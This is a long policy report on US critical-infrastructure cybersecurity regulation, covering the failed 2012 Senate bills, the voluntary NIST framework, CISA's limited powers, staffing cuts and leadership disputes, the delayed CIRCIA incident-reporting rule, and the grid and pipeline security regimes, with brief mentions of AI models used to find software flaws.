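Making the bill voluntary did not win over the business lobbies. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Rockefeller, Cosponsors Correct Chamber of Commerce Confusion on Cybersecurity*, the sponsors say they are "baffled," because the Chamber had recommended voluntary incentives in a 2011 paper. In *BRT CEO Letter to Senate Leaders Regarding Provisions in S. 3414*, the Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, predicts that the bill would lead to "check-the-box" security and static rules. The group conceded in a separate statement that S. 3414 created no new regulatory authority, but it feared that the standards could become mandatory, which was a reasonable reading given the bill's instructions to existing regulators.

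Some businesses, however, supported the bill. *Major Information Technology, Software Companies, Industry Groups Support Cybersecurity Act, S.3414* lists Microsoft, Cisco and Oracle among the supporters. They had less to lose than power companies did, because the bill kept regulators away from the design of their products. Utilities seeking certification would also probably have bought more security technology.

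### Two failed votes

The Senate agreed by 84 to 11 on July 26 to take up S. 3414, according to Voteview's *112th Congress > Senate > Vote 420* (2012). On August 2, a motion to end debate failed with 52 votes in favor and 46 against, eight short of the 60 required. The Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2012) shows five Republicans in favor, including Dan Coats, a sponsor of McCain's bill, and six Democrats against. One of the six was Reid, who supported the bill but needed to be on the winning side to call for another vote. That second vote, on November 14, also fell short, with 51 in favor and 47 against, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bill Summary & Status* (2012).

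Neither vote shows clearly how many senators opposed the security standards, because some who voted no may have been objecting to the procedure or to the bill's section on information sharing, which Grassley also attacked. Republicans complained that Reid had promised an open debate and then blocked amendments. Feinstein replied that Reid had offered votes on a list of relevant amendments and that the Republicans never supplied the list.

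### What a president could order without Congress

Lieberman told the Senate before the November vote that Obama would act alone if the bill failed. He said a president could have standards drawn up for every sector and have regulators impose them where existing law allowed it. But only Congress could protect companies from lawsuits or change the laws that discouraged them from sharing threat information.

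Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on February 12, 2013. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department, a year to produce a cybersecurity framework with industry. It also told the Department of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where an attack could have catastrophic regional or national effects, but placed no new duties on the owners of listed infrastructure. Like the 2012 bills, the order kept commercial technology products off the list. It directed agencies to share more threat information with companies, which a president has the authority to order because it concerns the government's own conduct.

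The order also required agencies that regulate infrastructure security to check whether their rules were adequate, and to propose changes if they were not. It could only encourage independent commissions, such as the one that regulates electricity, to do the same, because the president has less authority over them than over departments. In May 2014 Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, announced that the departments and agencies had concluded that their existing rules, together with voluntary partnership, were enough.

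| | S. 2105, February 2012 | S. 3414, July 2012 | Executive Order 13636, February 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Homeland Security, from industry proposals where possible | A council of agencies, from industry proposals where possible | NIST, with industry |
| Must owners follow it? | Yes, for designated systems | Only if an existing regulator requires it | Only if an existing regulator requires it |
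| Proof | Annual certificate or outside assessment | The same, for owners seeking certification | None |
| Incident reports | Required for designated systems | Required for the most critical systems | No new duty |
| Consequence of falling short | Civil penalties | Loss of certification | None |
| Protection from punitive damages | For owners who comply | For certified owners | None |

The move from S. 3414 to the executive order eliminated certification as well as the liability shield. Certification would have given outsiders a way to tell which owners met the standard, and the council could have publicly recognized those that agreed to it. When firms adopt a standard privately and nobody checks, they can't get the confidence in their neighbors that made voluntary standards work in the earlier model.

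### The framework at a small water utility

NIST held public workshops around the country and published the first version in February 2014. The framework is a list of outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of devices, with references to existing standards that explain how to achieve each one. It contains little new technical advice. It groups the outcomes under functions, which are the broad jobs of a security program. The 2014 version had five: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

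A hypothetical town water utility has six employees. One computer controls its pumps and chlorine, and the company that installed the system logs in remotely to maintain it. To use the framework, the manager first writes a current profile of what the utility does now, and then a target profile of what the manager wants it to do. The table includes a sixth function, govern, which NIST added later.

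| Function | Current profile | Target profile |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Nobody is in charge of security | The manager is, and reports to the town board |
| Identify | No list of computers or connections | A full list, including the installer's remote link |
| Protect | Staff and installer share one password | Separate accounts with a second login step |
| Detect | Nobody looks at remote logins | An alert for any login at an unusual hour |
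| Respond | Staff would phone the installer and hope | A rehearsed plan for running the pumps by hand |
| Recover | The only copy of the pump settings is on the control computer | A tested copy kept offline |

The differences between the two profiles give the manager a list of tasks to rank by cost and danger. Replacing the shared password and copying the pump settings come first because they cost very little. Alerts are useful only if someone is on duty to read them, so they may have to wait for next year's budget.

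The framework also has four tiers, which describe how carefully an organization manages its risk. At tier 1, "partial," it deals with problems as they come up. At tier 2, "risk informed," managers have approved some practices but not everyone follows them. At tier 3, "repeatable," the organization has formal policies and regularly updates them. At tier 4, "adaptive," it keeps adjusting to new threats and its own experience. Our utility is at tier 1. It might sensibly aim for tier 2 and stop there, because NIST recommends moving up only when the benefit justifies the cost.

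This flexibility lets the same document suit both a six-person utility and a national bank, but it also means there is no pass mark. The utility chooses its own target. If its board decides it can only afford a new password, the manager can record that as the target, meet it, and truthfully say the utility uses the NIST framework. NIST doesn't inspect anyone or issue certificates.

Congress wrote NIST's role into law in December 2014. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had supported the bill from the start, in its *Letter supporting S. 1353, the "Cybersecurity Act of 2013"* (2013). It evidently accepted a federal standard as long as the agency writing it could not enforce it. Version 1.1 of the framework, released in April 2018, added material on supplier risks and self-assessment. Version 2.0, released in February 2024, made governance a separate function and addressed organizations of every kind,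 not only critical infrastructure. It lists 106 outcomes, and NIST published short guides alongside it for small organizations that would struggle with a list that long.

### Use without measurement

The research firm Gartner estimated that 30 percent of American organizations were using the framework in 2015 and expected half to do so by 2020. But "using" it can mean anything from completing a full set of profiles to reading the summary, so these figures are weak evidence of how well organizations are protected.

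The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2018 that none of the lead agencies had measured how widely companies in their sectors had adopted the framework. Two years later, most agencies still had no method for doing so, and none of the 16 sectors had identified sector-wide improvements from using it. By 2022, the agencies responsible for three of the sectors had determined how widely it was used. Officials told the auditors that data was hard to collect because companies don't have to follow the framework or answer questions about it.

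Nobody therefore knows whether the framework has made infrastructure safer, more than a decade after the government chose it over a law with annual certification. The framework may well have helped. A utility that fixes its shared password is safer, whatever made it do so, and many security managers find the framework useful for explaining to a board why they need money.

### Who is responsible for national security?

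In *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies*, the international relations scholar Madeline Carr (2016) offers an explanation for why the arrangement stays so vague. She compared American and British strategy documents and interviewed officials, infrastructure operators and security firms. Politicians in both countries called the partnership the cornerstone or hub of national cybersecurity, but they were reluctant to claim the authority to impose tougher measures. According to the 2003 American strategy, the government could not, and should not, secure the networks of private banks and energy companies. The companies accepted responsibility for security only as long as it paid for itself. A witness told one congressional hearing that industry expected the government to deal with organized crime, terrorists and hostile states.

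When a hostile state attacks a private power grid, the company therefore regards the attack as a matter of national defense, while the government regards the network as the company's to protect. Carr argues that a successful partnership needs shared interests or, failing that, rules, and that this one has too little of either. Carr suggests that governments begin by admitting the problem and perhaps stop using the word "partnership," but does not go as far as recommending regulation.

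The events of 2012 fit this argument only in part. The administration, the military's senior cyber commander and a majority of senators wanted more authority, but they lost to a minority that didn't. The 2014 review fits Carr's argument better, because agencies that already had regulatory power reviewed their rules and decided not to ask for more power. Most of Carr's documents predate the framework, so the article does not test how the framework worked in practice.

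Defenders of the framework can reply that a voluntary standard doesn't necessarily stay voluntary, because once there is an agreed description of good security, others can insist on it. President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the framework in 2017. The same year, New York's financial regulator issued a binding rule for banks and insurers that closely follows the framework's five original functions. Large companies write the framework into contracts with their suppliers, and cyber insurers ask about many of the measures it covers. Ohio passed a law in 2018 that gives companies a defense against some lawsuits over data breaches if they reasonably conform to the framework or a similar standard. Connecticut came closer to S. 3414 in 2021 by barring punitive damages against such companies in most data breach cases.

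This is an achievement, and it probably produced better rules than the Department of Homeland Security would have written in a hurry in 2012. It also confirms the Business Roundtable's fear that voluntary practices would become mandatory. But in each case the pressure comes from a regulator, court, customer or insurer with power over the company, and some companies face less of that pressure than others. New York's banks have a regulator that can fine them, while the six-person water utility has customers who can't switch providers and have never heard of the framework. The utility's insurer may be the only outsider who ever asks about the shared password.

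## CISA, a lead agency with almost no power over industry

The six-person water utility can also ask CISA for a free security review. A CISA adviser would probably notice the shared password and explain how to replace it, but CISA could not require the utility to accept a review or follow the advice. Private owners' cooperation with CISA is almost entirely voluntary in all 16 sectors.

### An old directorate with a new name

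CISA grew out of the National Protection and Programs Directorate, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2007. The directorate's leaders complained that its name, which did not suggest cybersecurity, hurt recruiting and confused the companies they wanted to help. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018 renamed the directorate and made it a full operating agency within the department. Neither chamber recorded a vote against the bill, and President Trump signed it that November. Chris Krebs, who ran the directorate, became CISA's first director.

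The act passed easily partly because it changed little. One clause stated that it gave the Secretary of Homeland Security no new regulatory or enforcement authority. After the fight of 2012, a bill with new powers would have revived opposition from business lobbies. It would also have put the agency in conflict with the regulators that already policed banks and power companies, and with the congressional committees that oversee them. There was also a case for an agency that helps companies rather than punishes them, because CISA often learns of an attack only if the victim reports it, and fear of a fine discourages reporting.

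### Orders for agencies, offers for everyone else

Under a 2014 law, CISA can give binding orders to federal civilian agencies, but not to the military or the intelligence services. In 2021, it published a list of software flaws that attackers were already using and gave agencies a deadline for fixing each one. Directive 26-04, from June 2026, told agencies to rank their security updates by risk. The directive does not apply to federal contractors, though agencies must review their contracts with those that run or support their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Private companies may follow the same advice or ignore it. In CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026), CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, says agencies will get a directive, while infrastructure owners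 can expect more specific discussions.

Even federal agencies often fail to comply with CISA's directives. Starks (2026) reported in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that more than 75 percent of federal civilian agencies had missed a CISA deadline for securing their cloud software. The department's inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to compel them. The directives are legally binding, but CISA can't fine an agency or change its budget.

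For everyone else, CISA mostly offers free services. A utility that signs up for scanning gives CISA its internet addresses, and CISA regularly checks them for known flaws and sends back a report. A scan might show that anyone on the internet can reach the remote link to the utility's pumps. CISA says about 7,800 infrastructure organizations had enrolled in the scans by August 2024. It also has advisers in ten regions who visit sites, review emergency plans and run exercises.

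CISA plans with large technology and telecom companies through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which it opened in August 2021 after Congress ordered it to create a joint planning office. Microsoft, Google and AT&T were among the first members. Members write plans with government officials for likely emergencies and share information during real ones, but they can contribute as little as they like, or leave. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs. Members pooled what they knew, and CISA kept a public list of affected products.

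Congress also gave CISA a narrow subpoena power in 2021. CISA's scans sometimes find an exposed pump controller but reveal only its internet address, which doesn't identify the owner. CISA can then subpoena the internet provider for the customer's name and contact details, for no more than 20 devices at a time. CISA has a week to warn the owner, who is free to ignore the warning.

Chemical plants used to be the one large exception. The old directorate and then CISA regulated their security for sixteen years. Plants had to report holding more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals. Officials ranked the plants by risk, and those at high risk had to write security plans covering everything from fences to control systems. Inspectors checked the plans on site, and the government could fine a plant or shut it down.

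Senator Grassley attacked this program's slow start in 2012. By 2023 it had worked through its backlog and covered about 3,200 plants, and CISA said that more than a third of its inspections found at least one security gap. In July 2023, with the program's legal authority about to expire, the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, and the chemical industry's main trade group also wanted it to continue. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who later held up the information-sharing law, objected to a quick vote. The authority lapsed on July 28, which left CISA with only free advice to offer chemical plants.

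### The reporting duty that still has no rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which President Biden signed in March 2022, would give CISA its first real power over companies in every sector. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the law to two attacks that showed how little the government could see. In one, Russian spies hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. In the other, ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel line in 2021. Colonial called the FBI, which brought in CISA. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, told senators he didn't think the company would otherwise have called his agency.

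The law gives companies 72 hours to report a serious attack to CISA and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. If a large hospital finds its computers locked on Monday morning, and by noon its staff reasonably believe that this is a serious attack, the hospital must report it by noon on Thursday. If it pays the attackers at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, it must report the payment by 6 p.m. on Thursday. Under CISA's proposed rule of April 2024, it would also have to keep its logs, messages and other evidence for two years.

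About 316,000 organizations would have to comply, according to an estimate in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), about 40 times as many as had enrolled in CISA's free scans. The proposal covers any organization in the 16 sectors that is too big to count as a small business, plus certain kinds of organizations regardless of size, including 72,000 defense contractors that already report to the Pentagon.

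A duty to report would make free riding harder and give the government an approximate count of serious attacks, which neither the sharing centers nor the NIST framework has produced. It would do less to speed up warnings, because the 72-hour deadline is much longer than the minutes a sharing center needs to pass one on.

The penalties are mild. If a company fails to report, CISA asks for the information and can then issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, CISA can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which can go to court. Federal contractors also risk losing government work. If a company reports on time, its report is exempt from public records requests and can't be used as evidence in enforcement actions. But Frank Balonis, a security executive whom Poireault interviewed, points out that these protections don't cover the incident itself or anything CISA obtains by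 subpoena. An honest report is therefore safer than silence, though a company's lawyers may still want to scrutinize its wording.

Companies have objected to nearly every part of the proposal. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* lists the range of companies covered, the kinds of incident that count, the short deadlines, the record-keeping and the overlap with other rules. The complaint about overlap is the strongest. A federal council that CIRCIA created counted 45 reporting requirements already in force in 2023 across 22 agencies. The complaint about cost is harder to judge. CISA estimated that the proposal would cost industry about $1.4 billion over eleven years, or roughly $400 a year on average for each organization. Most would have nothing to report in a normal year, but a company under attack would have to fill in forms while its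 engineers tried to restore service.

These objections reflect a worry about what CISA would become. Emil Sayegh, the head of a compliance company, told Poireault that CIRCIA would make it "a meaningful enforcement authority." That exaggerates its power over security, since the law sets no standard of protection. Even if the water utility were large enough to be covered, it could keep its shared password indefinitely without breaking any rule, as long as it reported its break-ins on time. But a company that now speaks frankly to a CISA adviser would have to remember that the adviser's colleagues can issue subpoenas. It might also reasonably expect a future Congress to build on the new reporting duty, as regulators built on the voluntary framework.

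CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then a target of May 2026. A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security added to the delay. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and it was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The public has not seen the final text. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. The agency released a more detailed reporting form in November and invited everyone else to use it.

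The administration says it has heard the complaints. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, says that a lot of attention has gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements. Cairncross lost the post in November. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the White House's new AI task force discussed that month how to encourage infrastructure companies to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. The government was still looking for ways to persuade companies to share information that Congress had voted to require more than four years earlier.

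### Krebs, social media and a third of the staff

CISA's work includes helping states protect their voting systems, which drew it into the dispute over the 2020 election. Nine days after the vote, a group of federal, state and local election officials called it the most secure in American history. Krebs publicized their statement while Trump was falsely claiming to have won, and Trump fired him five days later. In April 2025, after returning to office, Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs's time in government.

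Republicans also objected to CISA's role in reporting social media posts to the platforms. During the 2020 campaign, state and local officials sent CISA posts they considered false, such as ones giving the wrong voting procedures, and CISA forwarded them to the companies. CISA's defenders said the companies made their own decisions about what to remove. Critics, led by Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee, called the practice censorship by proxy, because a platform can't easily ignore a request from the federal government. CISA ended the practice before the 2022 elections. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over such contacts had no standing to sue, and it didn't decide whether officials had broken the law. CISA had no power to punish a platform, so the dispute was about whether complying with a request from such an agency is ever entirely voluntary.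 Companies that receive CISA's security advice have rarely raised that question, presumably because they wanted the advice.

CISA had about 3,400 employees when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and has since lost roughly a third of them. In *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), Sen. Mark Warner, a Democrat, says that most of those who left were senior career officials, and suspects that the administration wanted to punish the agency for its work in 2020. The administration says the losses were necessary to return CISA to its original mission. In its 2026 budget request, it proposed cutting $491 million and complained of "weaponization and waste." For 2027, it proposed cutting as much as $707 million and up to 766 jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*.

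Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025) describes an inspector general's report on $138 million that CISA received between 2020 and 2024 for bonuses to retain people with rare cybersecurity skills. CISA paid the bonuses too widely and kept poor records. These failings and the troubled indicator feed support an argument for better management. The report can't explain the staff cuts, because it appeared in September 2025, after most of the departures. Someone familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the agency's name reminds the president of Krebs and the election, not of dams or telephone networks. The administration could sincerely believe that CISA had strayed from its mission and also resent the agency.

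Critics say the cuts have done damage, but most of their evidence is anecdotal. Warner cites states and companies that found CISA slower to respond, and notes that five of its ten regional directors were serving in an acting capacity. An industry source told Axios that companies no longer knew whom at CISA to share threat information with. This is plausible harm in a system that depends on personal trust, but the claim comes from one unnamed person. Warner asked CISA for yearly figures on scans, risk assessments and response times since 2023, which would be much better evidence. Axios notes that some experts doubted CISA's effectiveness even before the cuts.

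### An acting director and a disputed nominee

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Andersen has been acting director since February 2026. Trump's first choice to replace Easterly, Sean Plankey, withdrew in April 2026 after his nomination stalled in the Senate. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the chief information security officer of Palantir, a data analytics company that does a lot of government work.

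At a hearing on November 19, LoSapio declined to say who won the 2020 election and denied that the Capitol had been attacked on January 6, 2021, according to ABC News' *Trump’s CISA pick rejects Jan. 6 as an 'attack'* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that Democrat Ron Wyden and Republican Thom Tillis planned to use holds to try to slow the nomination. A hold can't defeat a nominee alone, but it uses up Senate time, and Democrats take control of the Senate in January. Some in the industry also questioned LoSapio's plans for the agency and whether Andersen would stay, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump’s latest CISA nominee*. CISA says LoSapio has the technical skill and experience for the job.

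LoSapio, the nominee for CISA director, sees the agency much as Congress did in 2018. *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) quotes LoSapio as saying that CISA's "sole purpose" is to provide resources and information to defenders. *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026) reports that LoSapio also compared CISA to the 911 emergency line. The comparison suits the agency's work after an attack but leaves out any counterpart to the fire inspector, who can close a building before there is a fire. LoSapio promised the senators an analysis of the gaps left by the cuts but would not say that CISA needed more money, reasonably arguing that spending does not automatically buy security.

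The administration had by then begun to reverse the cuts. In June 2026, a few months after his department's budget request had proposed further job losses, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised to refill about 600 positions and described CISA as about half-staffed. *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances by September. *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026) puts the figures at roughly 400 candidates going through hiring or clearance and at least 600 more hires planned. If all of them arrive, they will nearly replace the number who left, but many will have to learn the job and get to know the companies from scratch. CISA is also spending a year reviewing which services to offer, under a strategy described in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure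 threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Much of the government's work on AI and cybersecurity has gone on without CISA. The agency never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and other agencies got access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, before CISA did. *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by June officials were considering whether to let CISA use the model to scan federal networks. In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

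Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA had no visible part in the task force. A month later, experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, which knows them. The White House says it is taking a "whole-of-government approach" and points to the task force as proof that it takes cybersecurity seriously. Running an urgent effort from the White House has some merit, especially when CISA, the obvious agency for the job, is short of staff. But the task force's leaders have no equivalent of CISA's regional advisers, whom they will probably need to reach small utilities.

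### Would more power have protected CISA?

One explanation for all this is that an agency that relies on goodwill is easy to cut, though the record of other agencies since 2025 only partly supports it. Such an agency has no licenses to issue and no cases in court, so nothing visibly stops the day after a layoff.

The Environmental Protection Agency enforces some of the strictest laws in the country, and by July 2025 it had lost about 23 percent of its staff. In April 2025, new leaders at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which can sue banks, tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. Power over industry didn't protect either agency, and it may have made them targets, since regulated companies seldom fight to save a regulator. CISA's critics in the administration complained about elections and speech, and rarely accused it of burdening business, so it would probably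 have lost staff whatever its powers.

Mandatory duties gave agencies more protection. A federal judge blocked the consumer bureau's mass layoffs in a case about whether its leaders could stop doing work that Congress had required. The bureau kept most of its staff through 2025 while the case went on, though its leaders dropped many of its lawsuits against companies. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health researches workplace dangers and can't fine anyone, so it has no more power over employers than CISA has over utilities. The government sent layoff notices to most of the institute's employees in the spring of 2025, but a judge ordered it to restore the lung screening of coal miners because a statute required the screening. By contrast, much of what CISA does for companies is help that the law allows it to provide on request but doesn't require.

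Enforcement powers matter more for what remains after staff cuts. A factory still needs its pollution permit when the Environmental Protection Agency has fewer inspectors, and a state or a group of neighbors can often sue if the factory breaks the permit's terms. When CISA loses an adviser, the visit to the water utility doesn't happen, and nobody else has a duty to make it. A duty on companies lasts only as long as the law behind it. The chemical program ended on a fixed date even though the industry it regulated supported it. CIRCIA has no such date, so once the rule is in force, companies would still have to report to CISA after another round of layoffs, although the agency might have few staff left to read the reports.

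## Electricity, pipelines and water under three kinds of regulator

CISA can't make a utility replace a shared password, but some sector regulators can. Power companies have had to meet federal security standards since 2008 or risk large fines. Pipeline companies had only voluntary guidelines until a ransomware attack in 2021 interrupted much of the East Coast's fuel supply, and they have worked under emergency orders ever since. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to inspect the cybersecurity of water systems, but it withdrew the instruction after seven months. Criminals and hostile states threaten all three sectors, so comparing the outcomes gives a rough idea of what it takes to impose security duties on infrastructure owners.

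### Electricity: the industry drafts and a commission approves

After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, utilities set up a voluntary body, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), to write operating rules. A larger blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's rules, which nobody could enforce. By then, much of the industry wanted Congress to make the rules binding, which it did in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

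The act divides the work between NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC's drafting teams, mostly volunteers from the industry, write a standard, and companies vote on it. FERC can then approve the standard or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to address a particular subject, but it can't write the text. Either body can enforce an approved standard, as FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) explains. The standards bind city-owned utilities and cooperatives as well as private companies.

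There are now 14 security standards. To comply, a company first lists the computer systems that could disrupt the grid and sorts them by impact. Systems at a large control center are high impact. At a power plant, systems that could knock out 1,500 megawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, are medium impact. For both groups, the company must control outside connections, check the backgrounds of staff with access and cancel a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. It must look for new security updates every 35 days, and it must report an attack within one hour of determining that a covered system has been compromised. Most systems are low impact, and companies have far fewer duties for them.

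The 2005 act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, which inflation adjustments have since raised above $1.5 million. Most penalties are much smaller. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations at a company it did not name, which the press identified as Duke Energy. The act also required FERC to let transmission owners recover reasonable compliance costs from customers through their rates. Power plants that sell in competitive markets have no such guarantee.

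*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations* (Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people who had drafted, applied or audited these standards. All 22 said the standards gave the industry a baseline of security, and 17 considered fines essential. They also had many complaints, including about the paperwork. One described a company that spent about 2,000 hours gathering evidence for an audit, and others said audits took staff away from security work.

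Another complaint was that the standards allow no mistakes. Suppose a company must check each of its 2,000 devices every 35 days, or about 21,000 checks a year. If it gets 99.9 percent of them right, it could still have about 20 violations to report.

Tom Ridge's 2012 warning that security rules would become checklists was therefore partly right. Sixteen of the 22 interviewees said detailed standards could force companies to follow outdated advice. The rules on password length and complexity, for instance, prohibit the long, simple passphrases that many experts now prefer. But General Alexander's remedy, rules that specify only results, also caused problems. Fourteen interviewees said utilities found the newer outcome-based standards hard to apply, and six said the standards led to arguments with auditors over their meaning. Small utilities often wanted detailed instructions because they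 had nobody to design their own solutions.

### Two gaps in the grid standards

The standards also change slowly. Many companies now run several simulated computers on one physical machine, a practice called virtualization, but until recently the standards largely assumed separate physical devices, according to *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis. In July 2024, NERC asked FERC to approve revised standards. FERC approved them in March 2026. They start in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

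The delay matters more for low-impact systems, because an attacker who disabled many small plants at once could do as much damage as one who disabled a large plant. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned in 2019 that the thresholds did not account for such a coordinated attack, and a NERC review reached a similar conclusion in 2022. NERC proposed a new standard in December 2024, and FERC approved it in March 2026, nearly seven years after GAO's warning. Companies will have to verify the identity of remote users, protect their passwords in transit and watch for malicious traffic. FERC estimates that this will cost a small company about $34,000, which is modest given how long approval took.

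Some of the delay probably comes from having industry write the standards. A drafting-team member told Sahin and colleagues that some small utilities joined the teams just to keep low-impact systems out of a standard. Other interviewees blamed the volunteers' busy schedules or defended the slow pace, saying a bad rule could itself cause a blackout. When FERC ordered a standard for monitoring traffic inside company networks, NERC's team finished it in about a year, but one interviewee feared that the team had not understood how hard the standard would be to apply.

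FERC has also been reluctant to overrule the industry. Six trade associations supported the new low-impact standard as written, but two members of the public objected that it would require companies to detect intruders without setting a deadline for responding. FERC acknowledged the concern but approved the standard unchanged, noting that companies must already have incident response plans and encouraging NERC to consider timelines in future guidance.

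The 2005 act itself leaves a second gap by excluding local distribution, the lines and substations that bring power to homes and businesses. State commissions oversee much of that network, and their security requirements vary widely. GAO reported in 2021 that distribution systems were increasingly at risk. By late 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers had spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that distributes electricity and water.

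Scholars disagree about how far to trust this arrangement. In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg use the history of the grid standards to argue that it is too simple to worry that a regulator relying on an industry's knowledge will end up serving the industry. That worry assumes that neutral expertise already exists and that one side holds it. In their account, regulators and companies create the expertise together, and their values and interests shape it. Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) are more critical in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, arguing that self-regulation worked when monopolies ran nearly every part of the grid and were clearly accountable for failures, but that competition and the shift to clean energy have undermined it. They are mainly concerned with keeping power reliable during that shift, not with cybersecurity, but blurred accountability is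 a problem for security too, since a company that can blame a blackout on someone else has less reason to prevent it.

### Pipelines: from guidelines to emergency orders

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has had authority over pipeline security since 2001, but for nearly twenty years it relied on voluntary guidelines. GAO reported in 2018 that the agency's pipeline security branch had shrunk to a single full-time position in 2014. With so few staff, TSA could hardly have written or enforced detailed rules.

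On April 29, 2021, hackers entered Colonial Pipeline's network through an old remote-access account that the company thought nobody was using. They had the password, which had probably leaked from somewhere else, and the account didn't require a second login step. On May 7 an employee found a ransom note from DarkSide, a criminal group. The ransomware had locked computers on the business side. Investigators later found no sign that it had reached the pipeline's controls, but Colonial couldn't be sure of that on the morning of May 7, so it shut the pipeline down.

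The company paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin the next day, but the hackers' unlocking tool was slow and Colonial relied partly on its own backups. It began restarting the pipeline on May 12. The shutdown had stopped a 5,500-mile pipeline that carries roughly 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. It affected drivers who had no say in how Colonial protected its old accounts. Thousands of gas stations ran dry, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and the average price of gasoline passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. The FBI later recovered most of the bitcoin.

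TSA issued its first mandatory cybersecurity directive three weeks after the attack. It required critical pipeline companies to report incidents to CISA, name a contact the government could reach at any hour, and compare their defenses with the guidelines. A second directive in July 2021 ordered specific security measures. TSA could act this fast because its statute lets it issue emergency directives without the usual public comment. A board of senior officials must then ratify them, and DHS's *Ratification of Security Directive* records that the board ratified the July directive within a month.

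TSA had moved quickly, and operators complained that the July directive treated pipeline controls like office computers. Unlike restarting a laptop, restarting a pipeline controller after a security update may require a company to stop pumping fuel. The Record's *TSA renews guidelines for pipelines* reports that the backlash forced TSA to allow more flexibility. TSA (2022) described the rewritten directive of July 2022 as "performance-based – rather than prescriptive" and said that it had sought extensive advice from the industry.

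Under the rewritten version, a company must identify its critical systems, separate its business and control networks, limit access and watch for intruders. It proposes how to do this in a plan, which it must follow once TSA approves it. Pipeline companies therefore help write their own rules, much as power companies do, but each negotiates only for itself. This is quicker than an industry-wide vote, but it requires TSA staff who can judge the quality of each plan.

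The directives are still temporary, lasting about a year each, and both the Biden and Trump administrations have renewed them. In November 2024 TSA proposed a permanent rule, which would also cover railroads and some bus companies. In January 2026 it was still seeking approval for the paperwork to continue the temporary requirements, according to TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review*. Nearly five years after the emergency, the requirements therefore still depended on a yearly decision by officials, and a future administration could end them by letting them expire.

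### The 2023 strategy and the water memorandum

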